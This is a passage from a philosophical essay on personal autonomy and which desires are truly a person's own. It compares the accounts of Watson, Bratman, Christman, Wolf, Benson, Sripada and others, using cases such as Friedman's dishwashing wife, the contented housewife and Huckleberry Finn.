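Watson himself looked for this authority in a person's judgements about what is good. He contrasted a picture of practical reasoning that he associated with David Hume, in which reason works out how to satisfy our desires but has no part in choosing them, with one he took from Plato, in which reason judges what is worth having and that judgement can itself move us to act. Watson restated the difference in terms of decision theory, in which an agent assigns a number to each possible outcome and then uses probabilities to find the action with the highest expected value. Reason supplies those numbers in Plato's picture, but in Hume's it only does the calculation once they have been supplied by something else.

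To value something, in Watson's sense, is to think it good, and people can desire things they don't value at all. He gives the examples of a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath and a losing squash player who wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother sees no merit in drowning the child, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. People can also have lasting desires for things they don't value. A man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work sees no loss in abstaining, unlike a man who chooses celibacy but regards it as a sacrifice.

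Watson defines a person's valuational system as the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead to her all-things-considered judgements about what to do. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the two coincide. They differ when an unwilling addict takes a drug she judges she should not take.

On this account, second-order volitions are a by-product of judging what is worth doing. A smoker who is thinking of quitting usually asks whether smoking is worth it, and only rarely which of her desires she would like to be effective. If she concludes that quitting is best, her reasons for quitting are also reasons to want her desire to quit to be effective. Watson can also explain why she couldn't be indifferent to all her values, as she might be to her second-order desires. She can reject any of her values by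 relying on others, but she would have no point of view from which to reject them all at once. An evaluative judgment therefore seems a better place to stop than a decision, because judging that something is worth doing already involves taking a side.

Watson also anticipated Friedman's case. He described people whose upbringing left them averse to divorce even when they see no justification for staying married. They may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about it, but in Watson's view this attitude is no more a value than hunger is. So if the woman who hates the dishes no longer judges, on reflection, that a wife ought to do them, her sense of duty is only left over from her training. Her hatred isn't automatically a value either, but it could contribute to one. Watson thought we value eating partly because we get hungry, and she might likewise value a free evening partly because she hates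 doing the dishes.

Watson's account therefore supports the limited conclusion of Friedman's argument but not the stronger one. It handles the contented woman less well, since she sincerely judges her role to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection using Benson's example of a student who worries about her looks. If she has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so fully that she values meeting them, her values pass Watson's test even though it is doubtful that they are her own.

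It is also hard in practice to find out what somebody values. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends she would describe as making for a good and defensible life "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". He admits it is partly a fiction that most people have an articulate conception of such a life. A desire can also affect a person's judgement while it lasts, so that somebody thinks an affair worthwhile at midnight but not the day before or after. Valuing something and desiring it both dispose a person to pursue it, so they are hard to tell apart from behaviour. But if someone is never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, that is evidence that she doesn't hold it.

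### Policies that organise a life

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that some attitudes get their authority from their role in a person's life over time. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the observation that adults reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as agents who persist through long projects. His *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) explains that plans settle questions, raise further questions about means, and rule out options that don't fit. For example, a woman who has decided to take evening classes for a year has to find a babysitter, and can stop thinking about jobs with night shifts.

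Bratman gives a special role to self-governing policies, which are general plans about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Structures of Agency*. A smoker might have a policy of treating her craving as no reason at all to smoke, even though she expects to feel it every evening. The review presents this as Bratman's answer to Watson's worry about hierarchies. Such a policy determines what counts in her deliberation and connects her actions over time, so it isn't just another desire competing with the craving. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, still classes the theory as hierarchical, because the policies that make up a person's standpoint are higher-order.

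Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that a person's intentions can be stable even when his actions are not attributable to him as an agent. His example is an unwilling addict who makes plans. We can imagine him budgeting for the drug, arranging his shifts around his supplier's hours and keeping to the schedule for years, while hating all of it. Bratman could reply that the addict has plans but no policy of treating his craving as a reason. That may be true at first, but after ten years he may have stopped arguing with himself and given the craving a fixed place in his deliberations, just to keep the rest of his life in order. He would then have something very like a self-governing policy, but he would have adopted it out of resignation.

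In Friedman's case, the woman probably has a policy of giving no weight to her hatred of the dishes, and has arranged her evenings accordingly. So her principle seems to be her own on Bratman's account, as does the contented woman's role. The principles people learn in early childhood are likely to be among their most stable. Stability is some evidence that a commitment is not a passing whim, but it doesn't help distinguish conviction from successful training.

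### A more thorough hypnotist

The hypnotist who made a non-smoker crave cigarettes and approve of the craving could also make her approval decisive, remove any inclination to reconsider it, persuade her that smoking is part of a good life, and give her a policy of buying cigarettes before groceries. According to every account so far, the craving would then be her own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the problem of manipulation. It affects any theory based only on the structure of a person's present attitudes. The encyclopedia's entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman as "coherentist", because each holds that a person governs herself when her motives are in harmony with whichever attitudes represent her point of view. To a strict coherentist, the origin of those attitudes doesn't matter, and an addict who doesn't object to his addiction is autonomous even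 if he could not resist it.

A coherentist can accept that the hypnotised woman's craving is her own, since everyone's first attitudes have causes they did not choose. If she lived with her new outlook for thirty years and defended it against her friends and doctors, we would probably come to regard it as hers. But this is very hard to believe on the morning after the hypnosis, even though the structure of her attitudes may be the same then. Over the thirty years she gains a series of chances to reconsider, and that is a fact about her history.

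The case is even clearer if we treat her attitudes as evidence. The hypnotist could just as easily have made her loathe smoking, and she would now be just as sincere. We can learn a good deal about his intentions from her attitudes on that first morning, but very little about what she cared about before they met.

### Whether she would object to how it happened

In the early 1990s Christman proposed a test based on this history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a desire is authentically a person's own if she did not resist its development when she was paying attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had been. She must also be competent to reflect. The hypnotised smoker fails the test, assuming she would have objected if she had understood what the hypnotist was doing. The test doesn't obviously start a regress, because she only needs to have no objection and doesn't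 have to form another desire that endorses the first.

In Christman's later version, a desire is authentic if the person would not now feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how she came to have it. Alienation here includes a negative emotional reaction as well as a negative judgement. The change seems to be an improvement. A pianist who fought her parents over every childhood lesson resisted the development of her love of music, so that love appears to fail the original test. It passes the later one if she is now grateful that her parents insisted.

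Friedman's woman might think back to her training and resent it. By the later test, her principle would not be her own. If she also reflected on how she came to hate the dishes and felt no similar resentment, the hatred would be hers. Christman's test can therefore support even Friedman's stronger conclusion, but only because of how this woman reacts to her past. Another woman might hate the dishes just as much and still be glad that her mother was strict. Her principle would then pass. This flexibility is an advantage over any rule that favours principles or impulses in general.

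Christman's test has more trouble with adaptive preferences, preferences that people have adjusted to fit their limited options. Elster's "sour grapes" are one kind. They form unconsciously and spare a person the discomfort of wanting what she can't have. If she could have watched herself losing interest for this reason, she might well have objected, so the test seems to give the right result in this case.

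Other writers apply the term "adaptive preferences" to preferences that come from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes poor working women in India who choose to stay with husbands who beat them. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse "painful and bad" but part of a woman's lot. She may never have given up a wish for a different life, so there may have been no change in her preferences for her to resist. But she did say the abuse was bad, and she might feel alienated from her acceptance of it if she examined how it came about. An observer who recorded only that she stayed would miss this. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences can be autonomous. Serene Khader, for example, holds that they are compatible with autonomy.

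Benson used his example of the student to argue against Christman's original test. He argued that her standards of beauty are so deeply ingrained that she would not have resisted acquiring them even if she had been aware of the process. The contented woman might likewise look back on her upbringing with only gratitude. Christman wrote in 1988 that the contented woman's values were obviously not her own in a real sense, but his later tests may imply that they are.

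To show that decisive identification isn't enough, Christman imagined a hypnotist who implants a desire in his subject and instructs her to keep identifying with it after she learns about the hypnosis. She would then know how she came by the desire and not mind. This is as much a problem for the non-alienation test as it was for Frankfurt. Christman can reply that the hypnosis has left her unable to reflect competently about the desire, and that seems right. But then it is her lack of competence that disqualifies the desire, and we need to know what competence is.

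### Being able to think it through

Some theories give priority to a person's ability to respond to reasons. *Personal Autonomy* distinguishes theories that require her to respond to her own reasoning from theories that require her to respond to the reasons there actually are. The first requirement is less demanding. She must be able to evaluate her motives in the light of her other beliefs and desires and adjust them accordingly, but many of those beliefs may be false. Indoctrination deprives her of this ability if it prevents her from questioning what she has learned.

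Rostbøll borrows a more detailed list of conditions from the philosopher Richard Double: self-knowledge, reasonability, intelligence, efficacy and unity. Rostbøll applies them to Frankfurt's willing addict. The addict may believe that he takes the drug because he wants to be someone who takes it, when in fact he came to approve of a craving he couldn't resist. Or he may know that the drug will kill him early, care more about staying alive than about the drug, and endorse his addiction anyway because he fails to see the contradiction. An observer can sometimes investigate these possibilities, for instance by asking the addict what he expects the drug to do to him.

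Requiring good reasoning avoids the regress, since the ability to reason well isn't another desire that needs endorsing. But it doesn't settle which of two conflicting attitudes belongs to a person who reasons well. Friedman's woman may be able to question her principle and still be torn. The contented woman may reason flawlessly from the premise that a wife should serve her husband. If that premise is the problem, a theorist has to require more than good reasoning.

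Susan Wolf does ask for more. In her best-known example, a sadistic tyrant raises his son JoJo to share his values. JoJo admires his father, wants to be like him and endorses his own cruelty. Wolf argues that JoJo is neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. She requires a free person to be able to recognise what is right, but not always to choose it.

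On this view, something is wrong if the contented woman's upbringing has left her unable to see that her interests matter as much as her husband's. The implication for Friedman's woman is less clear, because her hatred of doing the dishes might show that she can still see what is unfair about the arrangement, or she might simply dislike the chore.

Wolf's proposal depends on there being objective moral reasons, which many philosophers dispute. It may also confuse autonomy with responsibility, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that Wolf explicitly denied that she was modelling autonomy. JoJo's childhood may excuse him from blame, but it does not follow that his cruelty isn't his own. The distinction matters when inferring JoJo's values. He values cruelty, and an observer who concluded otherwise from his inability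 to recognise moral reasons would be badly mistaken.

Benson's early account does not rely on objective morality. He required a person to understand the norms that apply to her, as judged by the people and institutions she is connected with, and to be able to assess her actions by them. But the student in his own example understands the norms of her surroundings very well. To say that she lacks competence, Benson would need another standpoint from which to criticise those norms, and it isn't clear where he could get one.

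Benson later proposed that an autonomous person must also have a sense of her own worth, meaning that she regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct. He described an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a physician, treats her passionate nature as a mental illness. Because she trusts him and medical science, she comes to think of herself as incompetent. Her ability to reason is intact, but Benson thinks she is no longer autonomous, and the example is persuasive. The same requirement might explain what is wrong in the case of the Deferential Wife, who routinely counts her own interests as less important than her husband's.

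However, it doesn't exclude everyone who has absorbed an oppressive norm. One reply, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites Natalie Stoljar, is that the student may feel entirely competent to answer for her conduct because she thinks the norms of fashion are the right ones to apply to her. She may even have beauty treatments to raise her sense of worth. A contented housewife could likewise be proud of how well she runs her home.

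Westlund's account is related to Benson's but doesn't require a sense of worth. She asks whether a person is disposed to answer critics of her commitments. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate role. One is prepared to respond to challenges, even if she finds them unconvincing, and the other isn't. Only the first is autonomous on Westlund's account. This account is practical because an observer can notice the difference by talking to both women. But someone thoroughly trained in a doctrine may also have practised defending it a good deal.

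### Ruling out some desires by their content

If a contented woman can pass every test of how she reflects, a critic who still thinks something is wrong may have to object to what she wants. Strong substantive theories of autonomy hold that certain preferences, such as a preference for subservience, can't be autonomous whatever process led to them. Hill thought the Deferential Wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Babbitt argued that the wife would still choose to defer even with full knowledge, a vivid imagination and no mistakes in her reasoning, and that only a change in her sense of who she is would change her choice.

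Other theorists look at a person's circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Stoljar, Benson and Marina Oshana among those who require substantive independence, meaning that other people must not constrain a person as she forms her desires and plans. Oshana compares people constrained in this way to feudal serfs. On her view, a serf isn't autonomous, however content he is, because the lord of the manor controls his everyday affairs.

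These theories imply more firmly than the others that the contented woman's role is not autonomous, either because it is subservient or because other people control her life. They also imply that the principle in Friedman's case isn't autonomous, but not that the woman's hatred of the dishes represents her any better than the principle does.

The usual reply is that substantive theories license paternalism. If a woman's preference isn't autonomous, one of the main reasons for not interfering with her seems to disappear. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and propriety that veiling signifies, and their standing relative to other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women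 as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She would count any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless there is serious impairment or outright coercion.

A defender of substantive theories can answer that a judgement about autonomy doesn't entitle anyone to interfere. It might instead be a reason to offer a woman schooling, or an income of her own, and then respect what she decides. This is a good answer, but people who want to interfere are unlikely to be so careful. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, suggests that deference and autonomy are easier to reconcile if we think of autonomy as extending over time and into the future. On that approach, it would matter whether a deferential woman can still change course later.

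The content of a preference is a particularly poor guide to whether someone really holds it. An observer who decides in advance that nobody truly values a subservient life will dismiss every woman who says she does. He may have good moral reasons not to help her husband give her orders, but if he says that she doesn't value her role, he is attributing his own values to her. Hypnosis, self-deception and an inability to question what one has learned do give him reason to doubt that what she says reflects what she cares about, whether or not he approves of it.

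The table below gives each account's verdict on the conditioned principle in Friedman's case and on the contented woman's role. Only Frankfurt's and Bratman's accounts require a person to have higher-order attitudes. Christman's tests depend on how a person would react to her desires if she examined their history, so they involve reflection but don't need an actual hierarchy. The remaining accounts don't depend on a hierarchy at all.

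| Account | What makes a desire a person's own | Is the principle in Friedman's case her own? | Is the contented woman's role her own? | Needs a hierarchy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1987 | She endorses it decisively | Yes, if she has no reservations | Yes, if she has made a decision about it | Yes |
| Frankfurt, 1992 | She endorses it and has no wish to change | Yes, unless she is restless about the principle | Yes | Yes |
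| Watson | She judges its object to be good | Only if she still judges that a wife ought to do the dishes | Yes | No |
| Bratman | It fits her policies about what to count as a reason | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Christman, historical test | She didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have | Not if she resisted her training, or would have | Probably | Only hypothetical reflection |
| Christman, non-alienation | She wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on its history | Not if she would resent her training | Probably | Only hypothetical reflection |
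| Wolf | She can recognise moral reasons | Unclear | Not if her upbringing destroyed that ability | No |
| Benson's later account | She regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct | Depends on her sense of worth | Depends on her sense of worth | No |
| Substantive accounts, including Stoljar's | Its content is acceptable, or other people didn't constrain her in forming it | No | No | No |

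## The case for impulses, feelings and cares

Most of the accounts above place a person's own desires among her considered attitudes, such as her decisions, policies and judgements of what is worth doing. Some philosophers think these accounts often misdescribe people, because what a person endorses on reflection can be a worse guide to who she is than what moves her. Their standard example is an episode in Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*.

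### Huck and his conscience

Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck starts to feel guilty. He has never questioned slavery, and he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He is horrified when Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he cannot buy them. Huck decides to turn Jim in, feels relieved, and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Then Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He concludes that he was too weak to do the right thing.

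Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, observed that Huck can argue for turning Jim in, by appealing to property and to what he owes Miss Watson, but has no argument for protecting Jim. Jim's talk of friendship makes Huck unable to turn him in, though Huck still believes he ought to. Bennett called this a conflict between sympathy, meaning any kind of fellow-feeling, and a bad morality, meaning one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproved of.

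Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, used the episode against theories that identify a person with her reflective side. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and they call Huck's case inverse akrasia because his judgement was mistaken and he did the right thing by acting against it. Most readers think Huck deserves praise for his lie, which suggests that the lie came from him in some important sense. Yet Frankfurt's 1971 theory doesn't count the lie as his, because he did not want his reluctance to win, and neither does Watson's, because he judged that it should not. According to Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Arpaly and Schroeder think that Huck helps Jim for the right reason, that Jim is a human being like him, even though Huck could not have stated it. If so, his feeling is more than squeamishness. The novel gives this some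 support, since Jim's talk of friendship and promises weakens Huck's resolve.

Huck resembles the woman in Friedman's case. Both have learned a principle from the people around them, have a feeling that conflicts with it, and side with the principle. But Huck acts on his feeling, so his behaviour reveals it, whereas someone watching the woman would learn only that she keeps a clean kitchen. The woman's principle also harms the woman herself, whereas Huck's would have harmed Jim. The question about Huck is whether he deserves praise for protecting Jim, which concerns responsibility. One can praise him and still doubt that he was governing himself when he did it.

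We also side easily with Huck's sympathy because we hate slavery. Bennett's discussion of Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, is a useful check. Himmler thought it weak to extinguish one's human feelings and glorious to keep them while acting against them. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a lifelong division in his mind. If sympathy always revealed the real person, these symptoms would show that Himmler was decent at heart. It is far more plausible that his principles, which guided his whole career, were at least as much his own as his revulsion was.

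Bennett thought principles should sometimes override sympathy. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may have to hand the child over despite her pity, and principles help people behave well when they are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone. But he also thought people should be willing to revise their principles in light of their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Huck never considers this. He assumes that the morality he learned is the only one, and decides to give up on morality altogether. Bennett's advice is close to Friedman's idea that principles and impulses should check each other, though she was explaining autonomy and he wanted to improve people's morals.

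### The whole self

According to Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory, the whole-self view, an action expresses a person more fully the better its motives are integrated into her personality. Motives are well integrated if they lie deep and conflict little with her other deep attitudes. It makes no difference whether they come from reason or from appetite, so the theory doesn't rank feelings above principles. Friedman treated integration as something a person does, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder treat it as the state her attitudes are already in. A cutting remark from a generous man who hasn't slept expresses him only slightly, but the same remark expresses much more of a man who has resented his colleagues for years.

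In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith offer one possible account of what makes an attitude deep. They distinguish an attitude's strength from its stability under new experience, information and reflection. They describe a mother who will keep believing that her son is a responsible supermarket employee whatever the evidence. Her belief is irrational but characteristic of her. Similarly, an alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink did not move her, although the desire is so central to her that she could disown it "only disingenuously". Huck's sympathy seems to be his in the same way, although he would rather not have it.

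Arpaly gives another example in which a person's own verdict on her desires seems a poor guide. Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian, wishes she weren't, and does not want to act on her desires. If she read Frankfurt, she might conclude that these desires are not truly hers, but a sensible professor would tell her to stop suppressing her true self. Gorman, in *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, replies that two ideas have been confused. Some theories are about which of Lynn's attitudes have the authority to make an action hers for the purposes of praise and blame. The professor is talking about authenticity, meaning Lynn's deepest longings, including any she represses. Gorman thinks a desire can lack authority and still be authentic. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what Lynn values, because her longings are plainly relevant to that and her disapproval of them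 may come from other people's prejudice.

The whole-self view has difficulty when depth and fit favour different attitudes. A critic whom Bennett quotes points out that Huck cares about honesty and gratitude, which both seem to him to require giving Jim up. Huck's principle therefore fits well with much else he believes, perhaps better than his sympathy does. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that the sympathy lies deeper, since the principle is merely the only one he ever encountered. But their verdict then depends on how much weight depth should have, and I doubt anyone has a formula for this. The same difficulty arises for the woman who hates the dishes. Her hatred has lasted for years, but so has her principle, and she has arranged much of her life around it. The natural verdict is that both are hers to a considerable degree, which is less than Friedman claimed for the hatred.

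### What it is to care about something

Other philosophers give a special place to the things a person cares about. Shoemaker developed the connection between caring and emotion in *Caring, Identification, and Agency* (2003). Jaworska argues in *Caring and Internality* (2007) that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things even though they have little ability to reflect on their motives. If so, a desire can belong to a person without any reflection on her part.

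The most detailed version is the theory of responsibility in Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*. Sripada uses "deep self" for the attitudes that settle what matters to a person, and argues that it consists of her cares. A care is a lasting attitude with four effects:

- **Motivation.** She wants the thing for its own sake. A student called Katya catches a bus to get to class, goes to class to pass organic chemistry, and wants to pass so that she can become a doctor. At the end of this chain is a wish to relieve suffering, and that is what she cares about.
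- **Commitment.** She wants to go on caring. If someone offered her a pill that would make her indifferent to suffering, she could not shrug and say that she didn't mind either way. Even if she had good reasons to take it, part of her would feel the loss.
- **Evaluation.** She tends to judge that the thing is good, or that there is reason to promote it.
- **Emotion.** Her feelings follow how the thing fares. A man who cares about children displaced by war in Sudan is anxious when a hostile United Nations resolution is coming up, glad when the children benefit and sad when they suffer.

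Caring also directs attention. Sripada describes a graduate student, Raymond, who falls in love with his housemate Millicent and begins to notice the smallest signs that concern her. Nobody could learn that he loves her from a single choice, such as going to the cinema with her, but an observer who saw what he noticed, remembered and worried about would soon work it out.

Sripada's account keeps a higher-order element, since wanting to go on caring is a desire about one's own desires. He acknowledges this when he notes that Frankfurt came to a similar view of caring. But a person doesn't have to step back and approve of her care, or even know that she has it. The definition is still a little awkward to apply to Sripada's example of a young child comforting a crying parent, because it is harder to say what the child's commitment to go on caring would consist in than to believe that she cares.

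On Sripada's account, a person can be mistaken about what she cares about. He adapts Watson's example of a man whose puritanical upbringing taught him that physical pleasure is sinful. The man sincerely judges that it is and thinks he cares about sexual propriety, but Sripada says he may really care about pleasing his family and his church. One could test this by seeing whether the man's disapproval fades after he moves to a city where nobody he loves would mind. If it does, propriety was probably never what mattered to him. If he still feels dismay at his own lapses and pleasure at other people's restraint, Sripada's diagnosis looks wrong.

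The same method gives a mixed picture of Huck. His feelings certainly follow Jim's fortunes, but he also feels so miserable about what he is doing to Miss Watson that he almost wishes he were dead. That misery seems to be a sign that he cares about her too, or about not wronging people who have been kind to him. His concern for Jim seems to be stronger, which is enough to make his lie an expression of who he is.

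Sripada's account also implies two limits on such evidence. First, a disposition can exist without ever showing itself, just as a poison is still a poison if the person who swallows it also takes an antidote. A severely depressed father may care about his children yet feel nothing when they come into the room. Second, a care can cause behaviour that doesn't express it. In one of Sripada's examples, a father worries so much about a son missing in Afghanistan that he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His love for his son helped cause this, but nobody could infer that love from seeing him take an aspirin.

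Like the theories based on reflection, this one has a problem with manipulation. Sripada suggests that when the kidnapped heiress Patty Hearst robbed a bank with her captors, she acted from attitudes they had drilled into her, not from her deep self. But he also holds that any attitude with the four effects is a care. If a captor were skilful enough to instil an attitude with all four, it would be part of his victim's deep self by Sripada's definition. The contented housewife's concern for her husband's comfort may also have all four effects. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that acting from care makes people autonomous and that no procedure of reflection could, and this view seems to face the same difficulty.

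### Compulsion

If a feeling can express a person against her own judgement, we need some way to tell such feelings from cravings, tics and habits. In Sripada's example, an arachnophobe thinks her fear of house spiders is absurd. She cares about avoiding injury, but the mere sight of a spider sets off the fear without that care playing any part. So we would expect the fear to persist when she learns that the spider is harmless. Huck's reluctance, by contrast, depends on what he thinks will happen to Jim. If he had discovered that Miss Watson had already freed Jim, he would have had no reason to be reluctant.

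Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a harder case. He would take a pill to remove his craving without regret, so the craving is not itself a care. But he presumably cares about pleasure, as most people do, and the drug gives him pleasure. Sripada answers that the addict ranks his health and relationships far above pleasure, so taking the drug does not express who he is.

This answer fits badly with what Sripada says elsewhere. He describes a vain woman who is devoted to her husband but flirts with a colleague. He says her flirting expresses who she is because an action needs support from only one of a person's cares, and her vanity is enough. Yet she presumably ranks her marriage far above a colleague's admiration. If the addict's ranking excuses him, it is unclear why hers doesn't excuse her. Sripada could say that the addict's desire is irresistible, but he wanted a theory on which responsibility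 does not depend on whether someone could have acted otherwise.

In *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, McConnell argues that Sripada's account makes people who are struggling to recover responsible for their relapses, which he finds counterintuitive. Real addicts often care about something the drug provides, such as company or relief from pain. Even if it is unfair to blame someone for a relapse on those grounds, it would be a mistake to infer from her wish to recover that she doesn't value the company.

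Gorman has a simpler test. A motive is internal to a person if she approves of it to some degree, meaning that she would see something appealing in acting on it if she reflected at the time. When a dieter takes a second slice of cake, her motive passes the test, because she likes the idea of the cake even while she thinks she shouldn't have it. A tic fails the test. Gorman quotes a man with Tourette's syndrome who thought of it as a parasite and named it Misty. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often experience their compulsions as alien too, whereas some people with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder think that constantly checking the oven is perfectly sensible.

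The test relies on what people say about their own experience, which there is reason to distrust. Arpaly and Schroeder suspect that people who have simply chosen badly may come to experience the cause as alien to them, because our culture admires self-control and tends to treat lapses as medical problems. Gorman accepts that such testimony is fallible, but argues that sceptics generalise too readily from their own excuses, and that people with psychiatric conditions already struggle to be believed. I think it is sensible to treat a report of alienation as evidence and compare it with the rest of the person's behaviour. Someone who says that drinking isn't really him, but who chooses his friends and holidays for the drinking, has given us conflicting evidence.

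### Habits, prejudices and norms

Suppose a white woman who believes in racial equality tightens her grip on her bag whenever a black man sits down beside her on a bus, and is ashamed when she notices. Her shame isn't enough to tell us whether the reaction expresses her deep self, because on Sripada's account people can be wrong about what they care about, and their deep selves can contain bad things. If the reaction is isolated and she would be delighted to lose it, it resembles the arachnophobe's fear. But if she is also irritated when a black colleague gets a promotion, and relieved when a black family decides not to move into her street, she seems to care about keeping a kind of distance or rank, even though she sincerely believes in equality.

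Sayre-McCord and Smith's criterion may lead to a harsher verdict, because on their account a stable attitude is characteristic of her, and her reaction is stable if it has survived years of experience and reflection. Stability helps us predict what she will do on the bus next year, but it doesn't show whether she would mind if the reaction disappeared. I would rely more on the pattern of caring to find out what she values, because a habit can last for decades without mattering to the person who has it.

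The man on the bus need not know whether her action reflected her true self before he resents it. Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that anger and resentment can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the agent's deep self, her cares or the quality of her will.

Principles can also be mere habits. Rudy-Hiller adapts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. A person accepts a norm when it motivates her because it serves something she cares about, and is in its grip when it motivates her only through outside influences such as peer pressure or the habits of her upbringing. Someone who has kept a kosher diet since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her. Until then, her actions and words would both have suggested that she valued them.

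Rudy-Hiller uses the distinction to argue that people can be responsible for actions that don't express a deep self. He imagines a Huck who has the same sympathies but overcomes them and turns Jim in because he is merely in the grip of a principle. This Huck has expressed none of his cares, yet he seems blameworthy. A defender of Sripada could say that Huck must have cared about property or honesty to some extent. Rudy-Hiller replies that one can redescribe almost any action, including the unwilling addict's, as the product of some care, so a theorist who does this can no longer excuse the addict. This is a strong reply to deep-self theories of blame, but it doesn't show that cares are bad evidence of what people value, since few people would say that this Huck's betrayal of Jim showed what mattered most to him.

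The woman's hatred of washing the dishes isn't itself a care, but it may express one, and we can find out by seeing what it depends on. If she minds much less when her husband washes up on alternate nights, or when she is washing up for a sick friend, she probably cares about fairness or about being more than a servant. If she hates it just as much when she lives alone, she may only dislike greasy water. We can test her principle the same way. If she would be relieved to learn that nobody expected a clean kitchen of her, she feels bound by the principle without caring about what it serves. If she would still feel that she was letting her family down by leaving it dirty, the principle is probably connected to something she cares about, even though conditioning produced it.

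### Acting on desires one finds unreasonable

Some people find a desire unreasonable and still treat it as a reason to act. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister calls such people authentically alienated, after the neurotic characters in Allen's films. Killmister's examples include people who eat Twinkies they know to be disgusting, and people who sabotage their own careers or relationships and think that is just who they are. They sincerely criticise the desire while also sincerely believing that they are being true to themselves when they act on it.

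Frankfurt's 1971 theory implies that these people are fully free, since they want the desire to move them. A theory like Christman's may imply that they aren't autonomous, since they feel alienated from the desire. Killmister thinks each theory describes half of the case, because there are two kinds of endorsement. A person can endorse a desire as reasonable, meaning it doesn't violate her own standards for such desires, and she can endorse it as a reason for action. Someone who endorses a desire only as a reason for action is less autonomous than she might be, because part of her falls short of her own standards. But she is more autonomous than someone who acts against what she thinks she has reason to do.

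Killmister's example of Sally shows how hard these cases are to tell apart from outside. Sally is afraid of flying, knows that flying is safer than driving, and drives to her holiday anyway. She may just want to avoid several hours of terror, like an addict who takes a drug to stop the craving. Or she may treat strong emotions as a guide, and feel that she would be untrue to herself if she overrode this one. She drives in both cases, but if someone offered her a painless cure for the fear, the first Sally would presumably accept it, while the second might hesitate.

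Treating a desire as a reason also does not always make it part of who one is. Killmister describes someone who feels a sudden wish for a Twinkie and indulges it out of curiosity, because it is so unlike her. Another person might act on a shameful desire to punish herself for having it, as Plato's character Leontius may have done when he gave in to his wish to look at corpses and cursed his own eyes. In both cases, the person's reason for acting on the desire is that they do not think of it as theirs. To learn about their values, we would need to know about the curiosity or the self-punishment, because the desire itself would mislead us.

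### Perhaps there is no single true self

Even after we set aside tics and habits, a person may have several conflicting commitments. Sripada accepts this and calls the deep self a mosaic. Nobody can rationally believe two things she knows to be incompatible, but she can rationally care about two incompatible things. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, describes someone who values career slightly above family while at work, and family slightly above career while at home. Sebo suggests it is useful to think of this person as having a "work self" and a "family self". Neither self seems false, so a sceptic may ask what "true self" adds to a list of the person's commitments and the situations where each tends to prevail.

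Garnett (2017), in *Agency and Inner Freedom*, argues that dividing people into deep and shallow selves fails even where it seems most useful. We want to say of Jane, an unwilling alcoholic, that her own craving prevents her from holding down a job. If "Jane" means all of her motives together, then the craving is simply her strongest desire, and it no more prevents her from staying sober than a man's enjoyment of his book prevents him from leaving the room. If "Jane" means a deeper self that excludes the craving, then the craving does obstruct her, but as something external, like a locked door. Neither reading explains how Jane's own desires could make her unfree. Garnett concludes that a theory of which desires are truly a person's own does not help explain inner freedom. He leaves open whether such a theory might be useful for other purposes, so his argument gives the sceptic only partial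 support.

The usual practical reply to the sceptic is that Sebo's divided worker still has to decide whether to stay late on Friday, and other people still have to decide how to treat her. Both points are true, but neither shows that she has a single true self. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, argues that ambivalence is an ordinary part of life and need not prevent anyone from acting, and that the trouble often comes from how people respond to it. He makes an exception for ambivalence that damages a person's ability to make decisions from her desires at all. Outside such cases, the worker can go home on Friday without concluding that her ambition was never really hers, just as Droege could choose to be an adjunct without ceasing to be a philosopher.

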